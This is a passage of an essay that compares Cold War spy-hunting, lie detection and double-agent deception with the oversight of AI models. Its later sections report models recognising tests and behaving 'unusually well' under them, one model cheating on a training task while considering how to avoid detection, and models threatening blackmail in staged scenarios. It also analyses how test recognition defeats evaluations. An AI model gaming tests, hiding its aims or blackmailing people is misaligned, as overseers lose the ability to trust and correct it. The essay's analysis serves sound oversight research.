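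These results are so poor mainly because spies are rare. With the low threshold, 80% of spies and 16% of loyal employees fail. If half of the 10,000 were spies, 4,000 spies and 800 loyal employees would fail, and the test would be quite useful. Real spies may be much rarer than in the example. Taylor and Snow estimate that fewer than one in 100,000 people with access to secrets ever commit treason. At that rate, about 20,000 loyal employees would fail for each spy found. Their figure presumably leaves out undetected spies, so the true rate could be higher.

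*The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2002), the National Academies' announcement of its committee's findings, points out that this example assumes no spy tries to beat the test. The committee thought that some who tried might succeed, since a person can deliberately alter everything a polygraph measures, and a foreign service has good reason to train its agents to do so. Ames and Montes both passed polygraphs while they were spying.

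The spies in Project Slammer disagreed with this low opinion of the polygraph. According to the interim report, the polygraph was consistently the most effective security measure, and the spies saw the others as mere inconveniences. The two views can be reconciled. The National Research Council accepted that polygraph tests may well deter people and prompt confessions, but attributed these effects to the belief that the test works. A spy who fears the machine may confess to an examiner who could not have caught him. This gives the hunters an advantage only while the suspect knows less about the test than they do.

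### Judging a person's answers

Without a machine, an interviewer has to judge a suspect by his words and manner. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined the results of 206 published and unpublished documents, in which 24,483 people judged the truthfulness of 4,435 others. In a typical experiment, about 40 people each watched 16 recordings, just under a minute long, of strangers lying or telling the truth. The judges had no training or aids, and in most experiments half of the statements were lies.

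The judges were right about 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They recognised 61% of the true statements but only 47% of the lies, because they tended to believe what they heard. The results varied little between groups. Fewer than one group in seven scored above 60%, and the best scored 73%.

People are bad at spotting lies partly because there isn't much to see. Researchers have examined 158 possible signs of lying, and found that most were unrelated to it and the rest were generally only weakly related. Police officers and other supposed experts do about as badly as everyone else, though some psychologists dispute this. Science News' *Lie defectives* reports that Maureen O'Sullivan and Paul Ekman found a minority of therapists and police officers who were good at spotting the kind of lie they met in their work. Bond and DePaulo disagreed after reanalysing 142 studies with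 a method that corrects for the noise in short tests.

The 54% figure applies to judgements based only on manner and wording, and a mole hunter usually has more evidence than that. He can read the suspect's file, ask follow-up questions and check the answers. He may also know what the suspect stands to gain. *Overlooking the Obvious* (Bond, Howard and colleagues, 2013) tested judges on speakers who had an incentive that predicted whether they would lie. Judges who knew about the incentive could tell lies from truth almost perfectly, although the speakers' behaviour revealed little. Real motives rarely predict lying so well, but the result suggests that an investigator may do better to find out what a person gains from lying than to study his face.

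### Whether cleverer people lie better

If a liar's success depended heavily on out-thinking the listener, intelligent people should be noticeably better liars. The evidence that they are is fairly weak. Sarzyńska-Wawer, Hanusz and colleagues (2023), in *Are Intelligent People Better Liars?*, recruited 400 people in Poland and found out their views on divisive public issues. Each participant then gave two spoken and two written statements, arguing once for their real opinion and once against it in each pair. Other people read the statements or transcripts and judged whether they were sincere. Participants also took a test of fluid intelligence (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems) and several tests of memory, attention and verbal fluency.

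Only fluid intelligence was related to lying convincingly, and only in the spoken statements. Participants had to speak as soon as they learned the topic, but they could plan and edit what they wrote. Sarzyńska-Wawer and colleagues conclude that intelligence matters most when a liar has no time to prepare. An earlier experiment with 55 people had found no relationship. A mole usually has years to prepare his story, so fluid intelligence may help him less in an interview than one might expect.

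Some evidence also suggests that good liars are better at detecting lies. In *Good Liars Are Neither 'Dark' Nor Self-Deceptive* (2015), Wright, Berry and colleagues had 75 people, in groups of five, take turns giving true or false opinions, with £50 prizes for the best liars and the best detectors. Overall, listeners were right 51.5% of the time, no better than chance. But the people who were harder to catch were also better at catching others (a correlation of 0.47). Manipulative or narcissistic people had no advantage in either role, while those who thought lying more acceptable were better liars. Two older studies, in which people did not interact, found no link between the two skills. Wright and colleagues also report that age, occupation and education don't consistently predict who can detect lies.

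All these participants were ordinary adults, whose abilities differ far less than those of a person and a superhuman AI system might. The nearest human case of unequal minds is adults judging children's lies, but Bond and DePaulo's average doesn't cover this case because they excluded speakers and judges under 17. Research on how children learn to lie is less direct evidence. Sarzyńska-Wawer and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 47 papers on people aged 2 to 19, which found only a small correlation (0.13) between lying and the mental skills that help a person hold back the truth and switch between two stories. This suggests that lying doesn't require much mental capacity, but it doesn't show how often an adult would detect a child's lies.

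Parity therefore supported these methods less than one might assume. Two people with the same kind of mind can barely tell when the other is lying, even when they watch each other closely. Their accuracy of 54% is only four points above guessing, so a cleverer liar can't lower it much by hiding his feelings better. He could lower it further if he understood what his listeners take for honesty, because he could then make his lies sound more truthful than other people's truths.

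Some interview methods exploit a mental limit that the interviewer and suspect share. Sarzyńska-Wawer and colleagues describe an experiment in which police officers judged accounts of a staged crime more accurately when the speakers had to tell their story in reverse order. Lying takes more mental effort than telling the truth, and the extra task leaves the liar with less capacity to keep his story consistent. This method depends on parity much more directly than reading faces does, since a liar with a far larger working memory would hardly notice the burden.

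### Whether AI models have motives that people can recognise

An AI model has no pulse for a polygraph to measure and no debts for investigators to find. Graves grants that the four usual motives don't apply to it either. But models learned from human writing, so they might behave as if they had motives that people recognize in themselves.

Anthropic's June 2025 study of "agentic misalignment" is some evidence that AI models act for reasons people can understand. Anthropic gave models access, a goal, pressure and a way to act, which is roughly what one would arrange to tempt a human employee. In some set-ups the models leaked confidential information. Claude also threatened blackmail, and its reasoning can be followed without technical knowledge. If models generally behave like this, overseers could still predict much of their behaviour by asking what a person would do in the same position.

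The other view is that the resemblance is superficial. If Anthropic is right to blame fiction about machines that resist shutdown, Claude was continuing the plot of a story that the scene matched. Ames's wish for money explains what he did over many years and in different situations, but a story might affect a model's behaviour only when the situation fits. If so, an overseer who concluded that the model feared shutdown would make wrong predictions in other situations. Graves thinks that the fiction explanation, if true, makes the problem worse, because nobody knows what other stories have shaped a model's behaviour.

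Anthropic's attempts to fix the problem may help decide between these views. According to Graves, training models on examples of correct behaviour did not noticeably improve how they acted in ethical scenarios, while training them on the reasons for that behaviour worked far better. This looks more like a change in something general than the deletion of one bad script. But the evidence is indirect, and it doesn't show that whatever changed was much like a human motive.

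Whichever view is right, overseers can repeat the mistake of looking for Philby and missing Ames. The near-zero blackmail rate Anthropic later reported measures only a kind of misbehaviour the company already knew to look for. Graves also describes another model, Claude Mythos Preview, cheating on a training task, which a test for blackmail would not have revealed.

A plausible explanation for the cheating is that training rewards a model for appearing to complete its tasks. Overseers are better placed here than the CIA was with Ames, because developers know what they rewarded and can look hardest where lying would have earned a reward. This approach fits Bond and colleagues' finding about incentives and doesn't require the model to resemble a person. It would help less with an aim that developed by accident and had no obvious connection to any reward.

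### Catching a model's lies from its answers

An overseer who reads only a model's answers has no face or voice to judge, but research on people suggests that this is a small loss. Losing interviews that strain the suspect's memory may matter more. A model can refer back to a long conversation as it writes, so telling a story backwards is unlikely to be very hard for it. If it can also reason before it replies, it always has time to plan its answers, as the Polish participants did when they wrote their statements.

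The overseer has one large advantage in return. Police question accomplices separately and compare their stories. A developer can put the same question to thousands of copies of a model, vary the wording and the apparent stakes, and keep each copy from seeing the others' answers. If the model answers differently when the truth would harm its interests than when nothing is at stake, the overseer has good grounds for suspicion.

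Inconsistency isn't proof of lying, though, because models also make honest mistakes. A false answer is a lie only if the model had better information. As with spies, false alarms will be a serious problem if lies are rare. Suppose a model gives a million answers a day, 1,000 of them lies, and a detector performs as well as the polygraph does at the low threshold in the National Research Council's example. The detector will flag 800 of the lies and about 160,000 honest answers.

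Repeated testing could reduce this number considerably. The committee noted that doctors can follow an imperfect screening test with a more accurate one, but that no such follow-up exists for the polygraph. A developer can easily run more tests on a model. If the developer ran a second test on every flagged answer, and its errors were independent of the first test's, 640 lies and about 25,600 honest answers would still be flagged. A third test would leave 512 lies and about 4,100 honest answers. But the errors would probably be related. A lie good enough to pass one test may well pass the next, and a question that confuses the model once may confuse it every time.

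An interpretability tool suggested that Mythos Preview was considering how to avoid detection while it cheated, and Graves concludes that reviewing its output alone would not necessarily have caught this. This single case gives no detection rate. It also can't show whether lies become harder to catch as models improve, because it includes no comparison with a weaker model on the same task.

A more capable model should be better at keeping a false story consistent and anticipating follow-up questions, so comparing answers would be less effective at exposing lies. But it should also make fewer honest mistakes, so any remaining contradiction would be stronger evidence of a lie. Which effect is larger probably depends on how well the model understands how its overseers check it.

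## When the concealer understands the investigators better

In the best-known human cases where concealers understood the other side better than it understood them, they learned to predict it by watching it. There is little sign that they were more intelligent. Some worked inside the investigation, while others controlled the sources the other side relied on.

### Kim Philby

Philby had worked for Moscow for about ten years when MI6 put him in charge of its anti-Soviet section in 1944. The next year Konstantin Volkov, a Soviet intelligence officer posted to Istanbul as a vice-consul, offered Britain the names of Soviet agents in London in exchange for money and asylum. He said one of them headed a counter-espionage section. MI6 gave the case to Philby, who told his Soviet contact and delayed his trip to Istanbul. By the time he arrived, Soviet officers had taken Volkov back to Moscow.

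MI6 let Philby handle its response to Volkov, so he didn't have to guess what it would be. Giving the file to somebody outside Philby's section might have saved Volkov, whereas a cleverer investigator might have made no difference.

From 1949 Philby was MI6's chief liaison officer in Washington. Graves points out that this let him follow the suspicions of both MI6 and its American partners. American codebreakers had found signs in Soviet messages that a spy had worked at the British embassy during the war. Philby realised that this was Donald Maclean, a diplomat who also worked for Moscow. He followed the inquiry as it closed in, and arranged a warning through Guy Burgess, another Soviet agent, who had been lodging at his house. Maclean fled in May 1951, shortly before MI5, the domestic security service, was due to question him.

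Philby had not predicted that Burgess would flee too. The flight threw suspicion on Philby because Burgess had lodged with him, and MI6 recalled Philby and made him resign. Until 1951, he had been able to sabotage inquiries from the inside, much as Hanssen later used the FBI's case system to check whether he was a suspect. After he lost access to the files, he still got through his interrogations, mainly because his questioners had strong suspicions but no proof that would stand up in court. He remained free until January 1963, when a former colleague confronted him with new evidence and he escaped to Moscow.

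### Cuban and East German double agents

A service can also understand its rival better than the rival understands it, even with no one inside the rival service. The Washington Free Beacon's *CIA Fooled by Massive Cold War Double-Agent Failure* summarises a journal article by Benjamin Fischer, a former chief historian of the CIA. Fischer counted nearly 100 CIA recruits in East Germany, Cuba and the Soviet Union (later Russia) who were double agents and fed the agency false intelligence.

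The Cuban cases came to light in 1987, when the Cuban intelligence officer Florentino Aspillaga defected to the CIA. He said that about four dozen of the agency's Cuban recruits had been working for Havana. Later that year, Cuban state television broadcast a documentary about 27 of the false agents and showed their secret CIA messages and camera equipment.

The Stasi, East Germany's state security ministry, apparently detected CIA operations without a mole in the agency. Two former Stasi officers wrote that they had tried and failed to place agents in the CIA, but had detected every CIA operation on their territory through double agents and other counter-espionage. Markus Wolf, the East German spymaster, had identified a CIA officer in West Germany who was recruiting East Germans, and sent people for the officer to recruit. The CIA was also vulnerable to double agents in its Soviet operations,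 because it depended heavily on volunteers.

This arrangement would also have defeated one of the usual checks on an agent, which is to compare his reports with those of other agents. If the Stasi controlled them all, it could make their stories agree.

The Soviet cases depended on Ames, who had helped the KGB identify the CIA's real sources. From 1986 the KGB used double agents to send the agency a mix of true and false information. In 1995 the CIA admitted issuing 35 highly classified reports based on information from double agents and 60 based on information from sources it suspected Moscow controlled. Fischer also describes Aleksandr Zhomov, a KGB officer who offered to explain how the CIA had lost its agents. The agency paid him an estimated $1 million. He appears to be the officer whose story occupied CIA analysts for about two years during the hunt for Ames.

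The total of nearly 100 is uncertain. The Cuban figures of about 48 and 27 don't necessarily conflict, since Havana may have shown only some of its agents on television. But the Washington Free Beacon says the Cuban deception lasted 40 years, and in 1987 Fidel Castro had been in power for only 28. The claim that every agent in East Germany was false comes largely from Stasi men with a reputation to protect. Fischer had sued the CIA in 1996, claiming it had mistreated him for criticising its handling of the Ames case. Two former senior officials support the main point. Robert Gates, a former CIA director, said double agents had duped the agency in Cuba and East Germany, and Bobby Ray Inman, a former deputy director, said the failure had lasted more than 20 years. According to Fischer, the CIA defended itself by saying the false agents had still supplied some good intelligence. This doesn't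 contradict his account, because a double agent has to supply some true information to be believable.

### The Double Cross system

During the Second World War, MI5 caught nearly all the German agents who came to Britain and persuaded some of them to work for it. The Twenty Committee (XX in Roman numerals, hence "Double Cross") decided what these double agents could tell their German handlers. The British had also broken the ciphers of the Abwehr, Germany's military intelligence service, so MI5 could send a false report and then often read how the Germans had received it, whom they had passed it to and what they doubted.

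The decrypts revealed the system's most famous agent, Juan Pujol, before MI5 employed him. Pujol, later codenamed Garbo, was in Lisbon sending the Abwehr invented reports on Britain, and intercepted messages showed that the Germans took one of his imaginary convoys seriously. MI5 brought him to Britain in 1942, where he and his case officer invented a network of more than twenty informants.

In 1944 Garbo and other agents reported that a large army, which did not exist, was preparing to cross from south-east England to the Pas-de-Calais. Three days after the Normandy landings, Garbo told the Abwehr that the landings were a diversion. The Germans kept strong forces near Calais for weeks, although historians disagree about how much of this was his doing. The decrypts had let the British check beforehand that the Germans believed in the invented army. They also indicated that no German agent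 was at large in Britain to contradict the story.

The Abwehr also had reasons to believe Garbo, since having such a good source helped his handlers' careers. But it was capable of running the same kind of deception. From 1942 it used captured radio operators in the Netherlands to persuade a British sabotage service that its network there was intact, and London dropped about 50 more agents into German hands. Britain and Germany were fooling each other at the same time, which is hard to explain by one side being smarter. In each case the deceivers controlled the agents and could see how the other side responded.

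### Why tests stop working once the suspect recognises them

Feedback helped all these concealers correct their stories. A liar who can see his listeners' reactions can drop details they doubt and add to those they believe, instead of relying on one story prepared in advance. He therefore doesn't need a good theory of how they think. Investigators can limit this feedback by keeping their suspicions and methods secret.

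Investigators who test a suspect watch how he reacts, so a suspect who recognises the test can respond as an innocent person would. When the FBI sent a man posing as a Russian to Brian Kelley, an honest CIA officer, Kelley reported the contact to his superiors. A mole who saw through the ruse would have done the same.

Suppose an overseer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is scheming. A test exposes a scheming model 80% of the time if the model doesn't recognise it as a test, and never if it does. An honest model always passes. If a scheming model recognises half of such tests, it will pass 60% of them, because it passes all those it recognises and a fifth of the rest. The table shows how much one pass should reassure the overseer.

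| Share of tests a scheming model recognises | Chance that a model is scheming after it passes one |
| --- | --- |
| None | 2.2% |
| Half | 6.3% |
| 90% | 9.3% |
| All | 10% |

In the last row, the overseer has learned nothing. A failed test would still be informative, so recognizing the test mainly affects the value of good results.

### How well AI models recognise tests

A model under test usually can't read its overseers' files as Philby could, so it has to recognise tests from the material it is given. In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that over an experimental training run, the share of cases in which the model said in its reasoning that it was being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%. Researchers from both organisations later wrote on OpenAI's alignment site that such awareness has already influenced the results of alignment tests.

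Needham and colleagues published the main comparison with people in 2025. They showed nine leading models conversations from tests and from real use and asked which was which. The best model scored 0.83, below the human judges' 0.92, on the same kind of accuracy index as the National Research Council used for the polygraph, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. According to *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025), the models' judgements also correlated strongly with those of people. Signs of a test included testing vocabulary, a tool for submitting answers and unusually formal exchanges.

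In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) had 12 models judge whether 746 conversations came from tests (413) or real use (333). The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model in each commercial family did best. These results don't show whether models now do better than people, because the conversations were different from Needham's and no human judged them. Small differences in score may also mean little, because the choice of questions could change a model's score by up to 0.08 and all the models tended to classify conversations with Claude as real use.

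A score well short of perfect could still help a concealer. Suppose a scheming model misbehaves only when a situation looks more real than 99% of tests do. If the signs of a test follow bell curves of equal width in tests and in real use, a model that scores 0.76 could misbehave in about 9% of real conversations, and one that scores 0.89 in about 28%. Either model would have to pass up most opportunities to misbehave, but it might need only a few.

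These figures probably overstate how well models recognize tests in practice, since Li and colleagues asked each model directly whether a conversation was a test. They regard the result as an upper bound because a model that can't tell when asked is unlikely to notice unprompted. But a model could pretend not to know, and nobody has ruled that out.

Developers' system cards, the safety reports they publish with new models, describe behaviour that is closer to unprompted. According to Futurism's *Out of Alignment*, Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised many of its alignment tests and then tended to behave "unusually well". Li and colleagues note that the model mentioned being tested in 20% of cases at first, rising to 80% over its training.

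Anthropic's November 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.2 gives a different measure. According to cheema's *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), Anthropic used interpretability tools to examine records of its automated audits, and in 43% of them found signs that the model treated the situation as a test and that this affected what it did. The figures for three earlier Claude models were between 32% and 36%. But cheema complains that the card does not make clear whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Anthropic says the model's suspicion makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

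The trend isn't the same everywhere. The trade publication Forkast reports that, in Apollo Research's tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being tested in 16% of samples, down from 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. The newer model could have noticed fewer tests or mentioned fewer of those it noticed. In September 2026, OpenAI added a caution to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers its next flagship, that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability and should be considered alongside the findings on evaluation awareness.

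### From noticing a test to passing it

A model that recognises a test may not change its behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) summarises work by Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested. Nayan and colleagues found that recognising a test, acting on that recognition and controlling it are separate abilities. A high score for recognising tests is therefore weak evidence that a model could conceal anything.

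An informal experiment in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) suggests that this may be changing. The task offered a tempting way to cheat. Claude Fable 5.1 cheated in 57% of attempts, and in 53% when a line at the top identified the task as part of a benchmark measuring behaviour. For Fable 5.2, which has the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2, the same line cut cheating from 34% to 7%. The result is tentative, because peralice did the work in a couple of days and tried only one such line in one kind of task. It also doesn't show that Fable was hiding an aim, since a person may obey the speed limit near a camera without having any larger plan.

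A larger study found that models could recognise a test and still misread its purpose. Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen tested whether six models respect warnings and compared the results with the models' behaviour in similar real work, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The models said they were being evaluated in 57% to 84% of test cases and 5% to 24% of real-work cases. But they did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points.

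Hsu and Arnesen think success depended on what the models believed the test was measuring. Models that correctly guessed they should respect the warnings succeeded in 61% of attempts. Others thought they were being tested on resisting malicious instructions planted in their material, which would be a reason to ignore the warnings, and succeeded in only 23%. Hsu and Arnesen used only six models and matched tests to real cases approximately, so the exact gaps are uncertain.

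These models tried to predict their overseers and were often wrong, which is good evidence against a large modelling gap at present. But because of those mistakes, overseers who relied on the test would have thought the models less safe than they were in real work. A model that always guessed the test's purpose correctly would probably have looked safer than it was. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* reports that one outside evaluator has already declined to give an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

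### Whether AI can out-persuade people

A concealer who understands people well may also be able to influence them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested persuasion in four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first three, each person rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI persuader without being told which, and rated it again. The table gives the average change in rating, compared with people who chatted with an AI about something neutral.

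| Human persuaders | Change they produced (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 132 ordinary participants | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters, including 4 world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters had chosen the topics, spent about eight hours on paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Hackenburg and colleagues then gave 43 of them two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. The AI's lead over the debaters, measured separately within each experiment, was 6.0 points before coaching and 4.1 points afterwards. The debaters' own improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

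In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised funds for the charity. The canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence.

This advantage doesn't seem to have come from understanding the listeners better. The AI replied almost instantly with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters, who were the best human persuaders. The number of checkable factual claims in a conversation predicted its persuasive effect very well, and the AI normally made about 37, but about 12 under these limits.

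The effects also faded. Hackenburg and colleagues resurveyed participants from the first three experiments five to ten months later. Among those who replied, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of the human persuaders was no longer detectable. The participants were online volunteers talking by text to strangers, and the experiments measured average changes in opinion. A mole must predict what one experienced investigator already suspects and what would satisfy her, and the experiments did not test whether an AI could do that.

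They do suggest a risk for overseers who rely on a model's own account of its work. Participants could hardly tell when a persuader's claims were inaccurate, and inaccurate claims persuaded them about as well as accurate ones. Overseers who have time and records can check the claims, which most participants didn't do. They can also ask for short answers and take as long as they like over them, which should remove much of the advantage Hackenburg and colleagues measured.

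### What overseers can keep from a model

Overseers can also limit what a model knows about them. MI6 could have kept Volkov's letter from Philby only if it had already suspected him, but a developer can routinely withhold its test designs and results from every model. It can also try to remove published research on testing from the training data. These measures can't guarantee secrecy, because a capable model may work out from general knowledge how a sensible developer would test it.

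Overseers can also run a test, clear the model's memory and run it again. A person who has seen through one trap will be on guard for the next, but the model won't remember the first. In the earlier example, a scheming model recognised 90% of tests, and a single pass lowered the overseer's estimate that the model was scheming only from 10% to 9.3%. If the model's chance of recognising the test is independent each time, ten passes in a row lower the estimate to 4.6% and fifty to about 0.2%. But as with repeated tests for lies, the errors may be related, because the same unrealistic detail can give the test away each time. Overseers therefore have to vary the tests, which takes more work than repeating them.

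Training is a harder problem because, if a developer uses test results to train a model, the training rewards whatever behaviour passed the tests. The model doesn't need to remember any particular test, because the feedback has changed the model. This feedback is the closest equivalent to the decrypts that MI5 used to learn which lies the Germans believed. Developers can reduce the effect by keeping some tests out of training, and OpenAI's card for Astra now identifies which alignment tests the company built after training.

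Making tests more realistic helps for a while. OpenAI has built some tests from anonymised records of real conversations, but Infobae reports that a model may still notice inconsistencies in simulated tool responses. OpenAI also found that newer models may recognise an environment as artificial even if earlier models did not.

Overseers might instead make real use harder to distinguish from testing. A scheming model that can't tell the two apart has to behave well in both or risk exposure. In Hsu and Arnesen's study, the models sometimes mistook real work for a test, so overseers already have some of this protection. But it depends on models behaving better when they suspect a test, and Li and colleagues point out that a model might behave worse if it thinks nothing in a simulation has real consequences. Developers therefore need to measure whether suspicion makes each model behave better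 or worse, rather than rely on the result for its predecessor. The line about a benchmark barely affected Fable 5.1 but cut cheating by about four-fifths in the next version.

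## Hiding and seeking when one side reasons further ahead

In some contests both sides know every available move and are uncertain only about which one the other will choose. A reasoning gap should matter a great deal here, because the side that thinks one step further can anticipate the other's choice. James Angleton spent the second half of his two decades as the CIA's counterintelligence chief trying to out-think the KGB, and his failure is the best-known case of such reasoning going wrong.

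### Angleton, Golitsyn and Nosenko

Angleton had good reasons to take deception seriously. He spent part of the Second World War in London, in a branch of American intelligence that received decrypted German messages, and he knew about the Double Cross system. In *Cunning Passages, Contrived Corridors*, a CIA study of how writers have portrayed him, Robarge (2009) thinks the success of such operations was one reason Angleton later believed in a Soviet "strategic deception". Between 1959 and 1963 it also became clear that the Soviets had compromised Western agents and operations. Robarge thinks Angleton was justified in presuming they had penetrated the CIA too.

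Angleton's only guide to the supposed mole was Anatoliy Golitsyn, a KGB officer who had defected in December 1961. Golitsyn described a vast Soviet conspiracy to mislead the West and warned that the KGB would send false defectors to discredit him. According to a declassified CIA article, Angleton asked Golitsyn to help judge other Soviet defectors and volunteers, and Golitsyn found fault with all of them. Angleton also arranged for Golitsyn to see CIA personnel files to pick out possible moles.

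Yuri Nosenko, another KGB officer, first approached the CIA in Geneva in 1962. He defected early in 1964, about two months after the murder of President Kennedy, and said the KGB had no connection to the assassin, Lee Harvey Oswald. If the KGB had sent him to say this, it might have been hiding a role in the murder, and perhaps a mole in the CIA. The CIA held Nosenko for more than three years, much of it in solitary confinement, but he never confessed to being a plant. It eventually cleared him and employed him as a consultant.

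The argument about him could go on so long because each step was reasonable and reversed the one before. A defector who brings true secrets is probably genuine. But the KGB knows that the CIA thinks so, and would give a false defector some true secrets to hand over. Mistakes in his story suggest that he is lying. But the KGB would have rehearsed a false defector carefully, so perhaps the mistakes show that he is genuine, unless the KGB foresaw that inference and put them in.

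Evidence can help decide between two explanations only if it is more likely under one than under the other. Once an investigator assumes that the KGB could have arranged anything he sees, all evidence is about equally likely under both explanations, and he ends up believing whatever he believed at the start, which in Angleton's case was that Golitsyn was telling the truth.

The same reasoning could be applied to Angleton. Clare Petty, who served on his staff, came to believe that he was either a fraud or a KGB asset. Robarge finds that the one known Soviet agent inside the CIA in those years, codenamed Sasha, did far less damage than Angleton feared, and less than the hunt for him did. A CIA study of the "Monster Plot", the critics' name for the theory, did not settle how the Nosenko case affected the agency's work with human sources against the Soviet Union. Its writers had no time to study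 the question in depth, and the people they talked to disagreed.

Robarge credits Angleton with a brilliant intellect and a deep knowledge of Soviet operations, so stupidity does not explain what happened. Not everyone has accepted that he was wrong about Nosenko. The dispute was still a main theme of *Of Moles and Molehunters* (Cram, 1993), a CIA review of books on counterintelligence. Decades after the 1962 approach, Nosenko's first CIA case officer, Tennent Bagley, argued in *Spy Wars* that the KGB had arranged it to protect its agents in American intelligence. He posed twenty questions about the case and claimed that a "no" to any of them would discredit Nosenko. Bagley's critics reply that some of his essential evidence comes from former KGB officers he does not name.

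### Heuer's five paths to judgment

The CIA's *Richards J. Heuer Jr. (1927–2018)*, a pair of obituary essays, describes how Heuer, a CIA operations officer who had worked on counterintelligence and deception, reacted to the main internal papers on the case. Bagley had written about a thousand pages against Nosenko, which Heuer at first found persuasive. Then he read the reply by Bruce Solie of the CIA's Office of Security, which persuaded him that Nosenko was genuine. It troubled him that two opposed arguments, both apparently based on evidence, could each convince him.

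Heuer's *Nosenko: Five Paths to Judgment* (1987) separates the methods people had used to decide whether the KGB was deceiving them. They had asked different questions and often stopped at the first answer.

The first method was to look for a motive. The KGB had several, since a false defector could discredit Golitsyn, protect a mole and clear Moscow of suspicion in Kennedy's murder. But a service with a motive to deceive doesn't always deceive, and an analyst who starts with the motive can easily make the other evidence fit it.

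The second was to look for anomalies, and Bagley relied on this heavily. Nosenko's story had plenty. He had exaggerated his rank and invented a telegram recalling him to Moscow. But a genuine defector may also lie, to seem more important or to get out sooner, and Solie's side thought Nosenko was merely self-serving. His lies therefore fell well short of proving that the KGB had sent him.

Other analysts used a trusted source as a litmus test, comparing Nosenko's statements with that source's. The result depended on which source they chose. Golitsyn's statements counted against Nosenko, while later KGB sources generally supported him.

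A fourth method was to add up what the KGB would have sacrificed for the deception. Nosenko's information helped the Americans find microphones in their Moscow embassy and catch Robert Lee Johnson, an army sergeant who had stolen secrets from a courier vault near Paris. His defenders thought this was too much for the KGB to give away. Doubters answered that the KGB had lost little, because Golitsyn had already given hints about the microphones and Johnson had lost his access to the vault.

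The last method was to work out what each theory predicted and check those predictions against new evidence. Only this method required an analyst to commit to a prediction before he knew the answer, which made it harder to explain away an awkward result.

Heuer concluded that Nosenko was a genuine defector. He also thought that Bagley had argued like a prosecutor and Solie like a defence lawyer, each choosing the evidence that suited his case. Heuer's remedy, Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, is to list all the plausible explanations and judge how well each piece of evidence fits every one of them. The analyst then sets aside evidence that fits them all equally well, however striking it is. Nosenko's lies about his rank would carry little weight under this method.

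The CIA's obituary reports that, in an early success for the method, a graduate of a course Heuer helped to teach used it to show that Libya had fooled American analysts into thinking an accidental fire had disabled its chemical weapons plant at Rabta. This is a single case told by an admirer. The method still depends on the analyst's estimate of what a deceiver would do, which may be badly wrong if the deceiver is much more capable than the analyst. But the case suggests that the people who disagreed about Nosenko needed a better procedure more than greater intelligence.

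### Level-k reasoning

Game theorists have studied the same spiral in games simple enough to measure. *Fatal Attraction* (Crawford and Iriberri, 2007) opens with a remark made after the poisoning of Viktor Yushchenko, a Ukrainian presidential candidate, that a government that wanted to kill an opponent would not do it at a meeting with government officials. A game theorist would reply that if investigators think that way, a government would choose such a meeting. The CIA's spy-catchers made the same mistake as the speaker in 1985, when they assumed that the KGB would not arrest all of a mole's victims at once if it wanted to protect him.

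Level-k reasoning is a way of counting these steps. A level-0 player doesn't think strategically and picks whatever catches the eye. A level-1 player assumes that the opponent is at level 0 and makes the best reply to that. A level-2 player makes the best reply to level 1, and so on. In experiments, most people seem to reason at levels 1 to 3, and level 0 exists mainly as an assumption that players make about others.

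Crawford and Iriberri applied this idea to hide-and-seek experiments that Ariel Rubinstein, Amos Tversky and others had run in the 1990s. In one of them, a hider put a prize in one of four boxes in a row, marked A, B, A and A, and a seeker could open only one box. Both knew how the boxes were arranged and labelled. The B stands out because of its letter, and the outer boxes stand out because they are at the ends, so the third box, the "central A", is the least noticeable.

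Suppose a level-0 player favours B, and higher-level players choose at random between boxes that seem equally good to them. The levels then work out as follows.

| Level | Where the hider puts the prize | Where the seeker looks | Seeker's chance against a level-1 hider |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Central A | B | 0% |
| 2 | Any A | Central A | 100% |
| 3 | Any box except central A | Any A | 33% |
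| 4 | B | Any box except central A | 0% |

A level-2 seeker always beats a level-1 hider, but a level-4 seeker never does, because he expects the hider to be too cunning to hide at the central A. Thinking further ahead helps only if the player also knows how far ahead the opponent is thinking. The FBI agents who pursued Brian Kelley made a similar mistake when they treated his innocent behaviour as the work of a master spy.

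### Why seekers beat the odds

The experiment had 53 hiders and 62 seekers, and their choices were far from even.

| Box | Hiders | Seekers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A (first) | 9% | 13% |
| B | 36% | 31% |
| A (central) | 40% | 45% |
| A (last) | 15% | 11% |

Multiplying the two percentages for each box and adding the results gives how often the seekers would win. The first box contributes about 1% (0.09 × 0.13), B 11%, the central A 18% and the last box a little under 2%, for a total of 32%. If the hiders had chosen each box with equal probability, no seeker could have won more than 25% of the time.

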